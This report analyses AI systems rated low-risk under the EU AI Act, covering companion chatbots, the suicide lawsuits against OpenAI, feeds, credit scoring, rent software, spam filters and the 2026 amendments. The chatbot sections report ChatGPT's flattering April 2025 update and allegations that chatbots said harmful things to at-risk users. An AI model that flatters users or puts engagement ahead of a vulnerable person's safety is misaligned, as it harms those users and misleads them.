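Surveys show how common AI companionship is, but not how it affects people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers stressed that they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion also had human friends.

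*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed the same people over time, links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But after accounting for earlier well-being, among those who kept using chatbots, using one for companionship at the first survey did not significantly predict well-being at the second.

### Evidence of benefit

Many users say chatbots comfort them, and some experiments support this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than students who did not. But in another study the review describes, texting daily with a randomly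 chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

People often rate AI's supportive messages above those written by humans, but in most studies that found this, the raters did not know who had written the messages. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had preferred the chatbot found it better than a person. Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose one in future, whatever their original preference.

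Shi and colleagues also analysed what appears to be the same four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. Daily personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences away from humans and towards AI, while impersonal ones did not. This could help someone who has nobody to talk to or who fears being judged, but someone with friends who are willing to talk might talk to them less.

### Lawsuits over deaths

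The most severe allegations concern suicide. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not ended them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). The family also argued that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Another parent, Megan Garcia, had earlier sued Google and Character.AI, which offers AI companions, for wrongful death.

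OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both points are relevant, but neither settles whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say harmful things in between, and someone who is already at risk may be easier to harm.

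Courts will have unusual evidence in these cases, because the logs record what the chatbot wrote to each person. The investigators in Myanmar had no comparable record of Facebook's feed. But courts can't tell from the logs what the person would have done without the chatbot, and lawyers on each side can quote the passages that suit them.

The number of cases has grown. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits be coordinated, all alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health problems and drove some users to suicide (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In April a federal judge declined to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three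 more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

In August 2026 the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Unlike the social media case in Los Angeles, they had not yet reached a jury. The lawsuits show that some families blame ChatGPT, and they may make internal documents public, but the number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to a death.

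OpenAI began changing ChatGPT soon after the Raine family sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company started sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. By the end of October, it had widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

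### Laws on companion chatbots

US lawmakers have started to regulate chatbots as companions, which the AI Act's limited-risk tier does not do. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. That month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar minors from AI companions and restrict emotionally manipulative design, according to AIBM (2025), a research institute concerned with boys and men.

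It is hard to decide which products such laws should cover. AIBM distinguishes companions, which companies design to create attachment, from general-purpose AI. A third of the British adults in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used AI made for companionship. A law that covers only specialised companion apps would therefore miss most of this use. Even a law that covered every chatbot used as a companion might not address the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, because most of their participants were using ChatGPT for practical tasks.

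## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the six cases. The evidence entries are rough judgements and the delays are measured from different starting points, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Who rated it low-risk | Typical harm to one person | People exposed | Evidence that the system causes the harm | Who found the harm, and how long it took |
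|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political feeds | Facebook's staff, before the 2018 change | Slightly more political hostility | Over a billion | Moderate for effects on readers, weak for effects on parties | Facebook's researchers, after 10 to 15 months |
| Teenagers' feeds | The European Commission, which called recommender systems minimal-risk | Slightly worse mental health, perhaps serious illness for a few | Most teenagers | Fairly good for adults, contested for teenagers | Instagram's researchers, about nine years after its launch |
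| Content moderation | Platforms and governments, which saw it as a protection | A lost post, or for a few people a lost account or lost evidence | Over a billion | Strong that mistakes happen, weak on how often | Users and civil society groups, often within weeks |
| Credit scoring | Lenders, who saw scores as neutral | None for most, dearer credit for about 1 in 20 | About 200 million in the US | Strong for errors, contested for racial gaps in prices | The FTC, 23 years after the first general-purpose score |
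| Rent-setting software | Nobody | $25 to $70 a month | Tenants of about 4.2 million US flats | Moderate, and dependent on economic models | Renters' lawyers and economists, about 13 years after coordination seems to have begun |
| Chatbots | EU lawmakers, and OpenAI before its April 2025 update | Slightly more loneliness, perhaps a contribution to some suicides | About 1 billion a week | One experiment on loneliness, unsettled for deaths | OpenAI, within days for flattery; academics, after four years for loneliness |

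People found a problem fastest when a single person could notice it. Anyone could see the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, and users often notice when a post disappears. Where the harm appears only when someone compares large groups, as with rents and credit scores, finding it took more than a decade.

### Judging one decision at a time

Moderation, credit scoring and rent-setting software all involve huge numbers of decisions that look harmless one at a time, such as removing a post or adding $25 to a rent.

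This doesn't explain Facebook's mistake in 2018 or OpenAI's in 2025. Both companies tested their changes on many users, but Facebook didn't measure how politicians would respond, and OpenAI didn't test for flattery. Multiplying their favourable results by the number of users would only have made the changes look better. TikTok's assessment combined so many harms in one rating that a serious one could go unnoticed.

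### Optimising a stand-in for what people want

Companies can rarely measure what people want, so they train software on something easier to record. Feeds use predicted comments or viewing time, and OpenAI's April update used thumbs-up ratings. The software may then raise the measure in ways that people would reject on reflection.

This explanation fits chatbots and both kinds of feed, but there is some evidence against it. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with less divisive feeds reported somewhat worse experiences. If some users want divisive posts, measuring their wishes better would not remove the harm to everyone else.

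Rent-setting software doesn't have this problem, because profit is what landlords want, though tenants bear the cost. Lending software largely avoids it too, because repayment is close to what lenders care about. Content moderation has the problem in part, because classifiers learn from reviewers' labels, which can be wrong when a reviewer doesn't understand the dialect a post is written in.

### Many firms using one model

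When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make firms' decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement and nothing unusual happens.

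In this invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first in two-thirds of cases, and a shared algorithm does so in 80%. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently of each other and of the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

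| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own recruiters** | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the best candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45.0% chance, compared with 45.8% when neither used it. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second team of recruiters might have spotted her. The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough, and in this example both firms would gain if it ranked her first more than five-sixths of the time.

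Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm affects who goes without a job but not how many people do. Separate recruiters and algorithms also tend to share biases, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less variety than the 2021 model assumes. A single algorithm that pooled all the firms' information could outperform separate ones, though it might be impractical to build. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

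*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications that one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than would have if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

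This is good evidence that rejections cluster, but weaker evidence that the shared supplier causes the clustering, because a weak applicant would probably be rejected often even if employers used separate suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues found no such clustering in an earlier experiment with 108 large US companies, but its fictitious applicants had CVs designed to be equally appealing, which would make clustering less likely.

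Of the six cases, credit scoring fits the idea best, because one mistake in a credit file can reach many lenders, landlords and insurers. Moderation also fits when platforms share a database of banned files. Hedden and Raghavan's reassurance about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to moderation, because wrongly blocking one video doesn't free a place for another.

Rent-setting software is different because landlords allegedly profit when their rents move together, while both firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model do worse by sharing an algorithm. With feeds and chatbots, even without several firms sharing a model, one company can expose hundreds of millions of people to the same fault at once, as OpenAI did with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

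### Harm that only the operator can see

The pymetrics data also show that an overall average can hide harm in individual positions. US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

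Neither an applicant nor a single employer can see how applicants fare across employers. The researchers could compare positions across employers because pymetrics gave them its records and had no right to veto their findings. But about 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the extent of the problem is uncertain.

The harm from feeds, moderation and chatbots is hard for outsiders to measure because the companies hold the data. Facebook knew who had seen which posts, and only OpenAI could estimate how many of its users showed signs of distress. Credit scoring is a partial exception because Americans can obtain their own credit files, which allowed the FTC to recruit people and check their files for errors. Rent-setting software is a clearer exception because economists detected signs of coordination without access to RealPage's code.

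An operator that holds the data may still not know about the harm. For example, OpenAI's count of distressed users doesn't show whether ChatGPT made their distress worse.

### People who adapt to the system

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk-based laws wrongly treat risk as a fixed property of an AI system, because much of the harm comes from how people and companies respond to the system, often after a delay. Paz offers no data, but Facebook is a good example, since political parties said they had become harsher to suit its formula.

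Adaptation matters in some other cases too. Students stay on TikTok partly because their friends do, landlords without pricing software can raise their rents when competitors do, and people who have personal conversations with ChatGPT may come to prefer it to human company. In content moderation, adaptation mostly weakens the protection. For example, someone might speed up a banned video to avoid a match.

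The evidence on credit scoring doesn't depend on people adapting to the score, since a credit file can be wrong however its owner behaves. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the worry that a shared score encourages people to game it, because one trick works wherever the score is used. They reply that people can also game a single firm's algorithm, and that a score combining many measures would be harder to manipulate.

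Paz also predicts that companies will design products to fit the law's categories without making them safer. The six cases cannot test this prediction, because most of the harms began before the AI Act.

### Where the cases differ

The losses differ in kind. Money is the easiest to add up and return, and courts have already approved payments to renters. Nobody can restore the 90 minutes that a protest movement lost on a day of action, and depression and damage to an election are much harder to quantify.

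The cases also differ in whether the software malfunctioned. A wrong debt in a credit file and a wrongful account ban are errors, so greater accuracy would help. Engagement-based ranking can do harm while working as its designers intended, and a model that predicts comments more accurately may also be better at finding provocative posts. Rent-setting software may likewise raise rents because it serves landlords well. The chatbot cases include both kinds of harm. OpenAI withdrew the April update as a mistake, but milder flattery remains common in models that companies consider fit for release.

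The evidence is strongest where harms are easy to count, such as errors in credit files, and weakest for some of the most serious allegations, such as those about the roles of Facebook in the violence in Myanmar and ChatGPT in suicides. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) draws on the legal scholar Julia Black's work to distinguish risks from deep uncertainties, where no one can calculate how likely or how bad an outcome is. A low rating can therefore mean that someone estimated the harm to be small or that nobody could estimate it.

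### The problem with choosing cases by their outcomes

Six failures are compatible with almost any failure rate. If 20 of 10,000 low-rated systems had caused large harm, the rate would be 0.2%, and if 2,000 had, it would be 20%. Someone looking for six striking examples could find them at either rate.

The same problem affects the mechanisms. Suppose every harmful system optimises a stand-in for what people want, but so do 90% of harmless ones. Knowing that a new system does so would then barely help researchers judge its danger. A music app, for example, may rank songs by predicted listening time and do no significant harm. To find out which features predict harm, researchers would have to compare the six systems with harmless ones that were also rated low-risk.

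### Spam filters as a check

Spam filters are a useful comparison because the European Commission has repeatedly given them as an example of minimal risk. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether spam filters treated US political parties equally. The researchers created 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for emails from 236 candidates and collected about 318,000 messages between July and November 2020.

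In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones, and Yahoo's gap was about 14 percentage points. Among emails with similar wording or format, Gmail's gap was still more than 40 points.

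The difference in treatment is well documented, but its cause is unclear. The researchers had no reason to think it was deliberate and suggested that the filters might have learned from users who marked certain emails as spam. They could not observe how often other users had complained about each sender, so the difference may have arisen because one party's campaigns annoyed more people.

The accounts were also unusual because they had no history and each received about 20 campaign emails a day on average. Gmail marked a larger share as spam in weeks when more emails arrived, so the results may not hold for someone who follows one candidate. Users could also correct Gmail by moving emails out of the spam folder. After the researchers had done this five times, Gmail marked only about 5% of Republican emails as spam and no Democratic ones. Outlook barely responded to the same corrections.

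Iqbal and colleagues worried that the bias could influence elections, but they did not measure votes or donations. Suppose a Republican campaign emails 1 million Gmail users, and Gmail hides 67.6% of the messages instead of 8.2%, which is 594,000 more. If one in 2,000 of those additional recipients would have given $20, the campaign loses about $6,000 per mailing, or $1.2 million over 200 mailings. This could matter in a close race, but the donors keep their money, so the harm is mainly unfairness between the parties.

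Like the systems in the six cases, spam filters make individually trivial decisions, may learn from an imperfect signal, and produce an overall pattern that only the operator can see. But nobody has shown that this bias caused large harm, and filters block a great deal of junk and fraud. The low rating is still reasonable on this evidence, although a study of donations or turnout could change that.

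### Recorded incidents sorted by risk tier

The public AI Incident Database covers far more systems than the six case studies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the database's reports by the AI Act's risk tiers. It puts 5% of incidents in the unacceptable tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, which leaves 69% in the lower tiers or unclassified. An older version of the page gave 3% and 35% for the top two tiers.

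Most low ratings may still be correct despite these cases. Suppose 90% of AI systems are in the lower tiers and produce 69% of incidents. The other 10% then produce 31%, or about four times as many per system, as one would hope if the tiers worked. Many recorded incidents also involve deliberate misuse, such as scams, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

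The labels are uncertain. Mylius, who built the sorting tool, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). Zhang, Ye and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of 54,386 incidents from news reports (*RiskNet*, 2026), but the model they used to assign AI Act tiers was right only 54% of the time in tests.

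Diffuse harm is especially likely to be missing from incident databases. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm "event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). A tenant who is overcharged $25 on a rent that looks normal sees no event to report. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with a broader definition that includes circumstances and series of events, but someone still has to notice them.

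Zhang and colleagues counted a report as an incident only if it identified an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. In a sample of 2,000 news items about AI, 193 met this standard and 407 discussed risks more generally. They excluded the general discussions from the count because it is hard to tell whether two such articles concern the same event. That is sensible for counting accidents, but it leaves out much of the reporting on gradual harm. Similarly, by 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that did not meet its criteria, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate category of "issues" for them.

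Even when a database includes a diffuse harm, a simple count of incidents gives it little weight. The Equifax fault, which lowered more than 600,000 scores, would count as one incident, the same as one deepfake. The counts are also incomplete. Atherton, who works on the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that the database receives only some of those. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, but the count may be close to zero for harms that nobody notices.

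To estimate how often low ratings are wrong, researchers would need to draw a random sample of low-rated systems and measure each one's effects, whether or not anyone had complained.

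## How the EU AI Act's lists treat these systems

Of the six systems, only credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add the feeds of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. In 2026 lawmakers amended much of the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but added nothing to the list. They also banned one kind of AI system, less than a year after it caused a scandal.

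### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety part of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. None of the six systems fits this description. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording.

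The entries are narrow. Under essential services, for example, the list includes software that prices life or health insurance for individuals, but not software that prices flats.

Most entries also depend on what the maker intends the system to do. The list includes AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or the way people vote. A chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters would be high-risk. Facebook's 2018 formula would not be, even if the parties were right that it made their campaigns nastier, because Facebook intended it to increase interaction.

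Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It has to meet one of four conditions. The examples below are invented and concern a bank that lends to consumers.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts loan documents by type |
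| Improves the result of work a person has finished | Corrects the grammar in a loan officer's report |
| Detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human judgement | Points out that an officer has become stricter than last year |
| Prepares for an assessment | Translates an applicant's payslips |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour, as credit scoring does. But profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A social media feed profiles its users but stays outside the high-risk tier because its use isn't on the list.

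The exemption depends on how much a system influences each decision, and the Act doesn't mention the number of decisions. Suppose a tool summarises 2 million loan applications a year without profiling anyone, and its wording changes the outcome for one applicant in 200. Its maker might consider it exempt because it barely influences any single decision, but it changes 10,000 outcomes a year.

Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for exemption from the high-risk category. If they claim the exemption, they must write down their assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. The new regulation removes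 two items from the registration form, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. One was a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, so the public will see which condition a provider relies on but not its reasoning.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

A scandal in the Netherlands shows why the rule on profiling matters. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model didn't refuse or reclaim anyone's benefit, so its operators could have described it as a way to decide which files to read first. But one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

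Much of the harm came from what happened after a file was selected. Officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their own small share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court abandoned that reading only in October 2019. Officials also treated all the customers of some childcare agencies as suspected fraudsters, which required no model. Thousands of families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced ruinous repayment demands.

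Under the AI Act, such a model would very probably be high-risk. The list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency could not exempt the model by arguing that choosing files to check is only preparation, because a model that scores people using their personal data is profiling them. The list's exception for detecting financial fraud would not apply either, since it belongs to the entry on credit scoring. The agency's best argument would be that choosing whom to check is not evaluating eligibility, but the checks were meant to find people who were not eligible.

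The high-risk duties would have dealt with only part of the problem. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, which should have drawn attention to the use of citizenship. But they need to assess only the risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information, and no change to the software could have softened the repayment rule. An authority that was already using such a model when the duties began would also have until August 2030 to comply.

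### Duties that depend on the tier

Most of the Act's requirements for AI products apply only to the high-risk tier. Providers of high-risk systems must look for risks throughout a system's life, test it before it goes on the market and consider whether it is likely to harm children. They must also keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and monitor how the system performs in use.

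The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities, and it places a similar duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. It places no such duty on companies that make feeds, moderation classifiers or rent-setting software.

Even a high-risk system could cause diffuse harm without anyone having to file a report. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction with grave results, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A fault like Equifax's would probably qualify only if it breached such a law. A model that is slightly less accurate for people with thin credit files may never produce an incident.

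### Adding a use to the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. Either Parliament or the Council can block an addition by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Any added use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as systems already on the list.

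The Commission must consider 11 criteria when judging the second condition. Unlike the Act's definition of risk, these criteria include scale, both how widely people use the system and whether the harm could "affect multiple persons". Others include whether the people affected can realistically opt out, whether their age or circumstances make them vulnerable, how easily the harm can be reversed, how large the system's benefits are, and whether other EU laws already provide protection.

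The standard of evidence is fairly low. The Commission can consider both harm that has already occurred and "significant concerns" that harm is likely, which reports or documented allegations can demonstrate. It would not have to wait for researchers to settle their dispute about teenagers and social media.

These criteria would strongly favor listing teenagers' feeds. Most teenagers use the feeds, teenagers are young, and many cannot easily leave while their friends stay. The benefits of social media and the existence of the Digital Services Act would count against listing them. But the Commission would never weigh these points, because none of the eight areas obviously covers the mental health of people using a consumer product. For the same reason, it could not list content moderation or chatbots that people use for company.

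Political feeds are more likely to qualify, since one listed area includes "democratic processes". Rent-setting software might fit under access to essential private services, and Parliament's 2023 draft counted housing as an essential service. But it would be hard to show that an overcharge of $25 a month threatens anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, however many tenants pay it.

The Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list is delayed. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to *Article 7*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law. The amended Act postpones the whole section that contains Article 7. The Commission received the power for five years from August 2024, so it could use it for only about 20 months of the first term. The term then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

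### Why feeds are not on the list

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not list recommender systems. On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted for hundreds of amendments (European Parliament, 2024). Amendment 740 would have made recommender systems high-risk if they recommended users' posts on a social media platform that was a "very large online platform", meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That would have included the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

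Parliament justified the amendment by the number of people who use these platforms, arguing that at this scale they can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections. This argument is about diffuse and societal harm and doesn't depend on showing that a feed seriously harms any particular user.

Parliament also anticipated the objection that the Digital Services Act already covered these platforms. It wanted the AI Act's technical requirements to complement that law by helping platforms meet their duty to assess society-wide risks. The authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act would have enforced the new entry too.

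Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In a September 2023 paper, the Council of the European Union (2023) asked governments for flexibility on the list before the next round of talks. In a later paper, it described the list as one of three "more controversial" topics in that round, on 2 and 3 October. By the time the institutions reached a deal in December, recommender systems were off the list. Another of Parliament's additions, the entry on AI intended to influence elections, stayed in almost word for word.

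The reasons for dropping feeds are less clear than the reasons for including them. Social Europe's *The AI Act*, a commentary written just after the deal, noted that negotiators had dealt with 21 open issues in 36 hours and that it remained unclear what they had traded. The European Commission justified the low rating by saying that recommender systems pose minimal or no risk to citizens' rights or safety. That may be true of a shop's product suggestions, but it does not address Parliament's argument about platforms with tens of millions of users. Overlap with the Digital Services Act is a more plausible reason, though this is an inference.

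In 2026 lawmakers came close to accepting Parliament's argument. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain the regulation's purpose, justify central supervision of the largest platforms by their "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". But the regulation left those platforms' recommender systems off the high-risk list.

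A high-risk rating would not necessarily have made feeds less harmful. The Act's requirements on accuracy and data quality suit systems that do harm by making mistakes, but a feed can do harm while predicting users' reactions correctly. The duty to assess risks to health, with particular attention to children, would have been more useful. TikTok would have had to assess these risks under the AI Act as well as the Digital Services Act.

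### The six systems under the amended Act

The table applies the Act as amended in July 2026 to each of the six systems, assuming that someone uses it in the EU.

| System | On the high-risk list? | Other rules in the AI Act that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Political feeds | No, unless the maker intends them to influence votes | Ban on harmful manipulation |
| Teenagers' feeds | No | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's age |
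| Content moderation | No | None specific to moderation |
| Credit scoring | Yes, except for detecting financial fraud | Duties start on 2 December 2027, with an exception for older systems |
| Rent-setting software | No | None specific to rents |
| General-purpose chatbots | No, unless the maker intends them for a listed use | Duty to disclose that they are AI, the same two bans as for teenagers' feeds, and duties on the underlying model |

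The two bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025. The first covers AI that uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban would be hard to apply to engagement-based ranking, because a regulator would have to show that picking posts people will probably comment on is manipulation and not just a poor way to choose posts.

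The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits teenagers' feeds and chatbots that children use better. It covers AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it can apply because of a system's effect, even if the company had no such objective. A regulator would still have to show significant harm. The small average effects that researchers have found for adults and students would be weak evidence of that, and evidence that a feed had made some children seriously ill would be much stronger. Adding up small harms would be difficult under this ban because the significant harm has to fall on "that person or another person". The ban on manipulation also mentions harm to a "group of persons", so many small harms might count together under it, but the wording doesn't settle this.

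The 2026 regulation could make it easier for platforms to check their moderation software for bias. The EU's data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, which can make it hard to check whether software treats groups equally. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new regulation extends this permission to other AI systems but doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. A platform could use sensitive data to check whether its classifiers wrongly remove more posts by Muslims than by others, if no other data would do.

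### Duties on the models behind chatbots

The Act has separate rules for a chatbot and the model behind it. ChatGPT is an AI system, while the GPT models that produce its answers are general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Since August 2025, the makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the models to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content.

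Makers of the most capable models have further duties because of systemic risk, which in the AI Act means a large-scale risk that comes from the models' advanced capabilities. They must test the models, assess and reduce these risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules on models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. These models include GPT-4o, which OpenAI made too flattering in April 2025.

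These duties could cover some of the harms chatbots may cause, but it's uncertain which. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and to effects on public health or society that can spread widely. Loneliness among a billion users might fit that part of the definition, but the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weaker model can flatter people too, so OpenAI could argue that flattery isn't a systemic risk under this definition. Its opponents could reply that a more capable model is more persuasive and better company.

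As a result, the best-resourced part of the Act that applies to chatbots may not address their most common harms. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI does little to protect users from flattery. The duties on models are better suited to a model that helps someone build a weapon than to one that makes many people slightly lonelier.

### The ban after the Grok scandal

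One kind of AI system did move quickly to a stricter tier. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Before then, the AI Act mainly required image generators to mark their output as artificial, which does not help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her.

Lawmakers were already amending the Act for other reasons, so they could add a ban on explicit deepfakes without starting a new law. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists the ban among the main points of those positions. They reached a deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the ban as a response to the Grok scandal. Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June and the Council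 on 29 June. Under the regulation, the ban starts on 2 December 2026.

The ban covers AI that produces realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish pictures and edits that don't expose more of the body, such as changing the background.

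The new rules bar companies from offering two kinds of AI system. The first is a system made for this purpose, such as a "nudifier" app. The second is a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it without significant technical changes. The recitals give examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. X can therefore keep offering an image generator in a product like Grok, but it must prevent this use and correct the failures that people report.

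The ban is narrower for those who use AI. It applies to "deployers" who use a system to make such material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If someone at home used AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo, the case would fall under criminal law or the victim's own legal claim.

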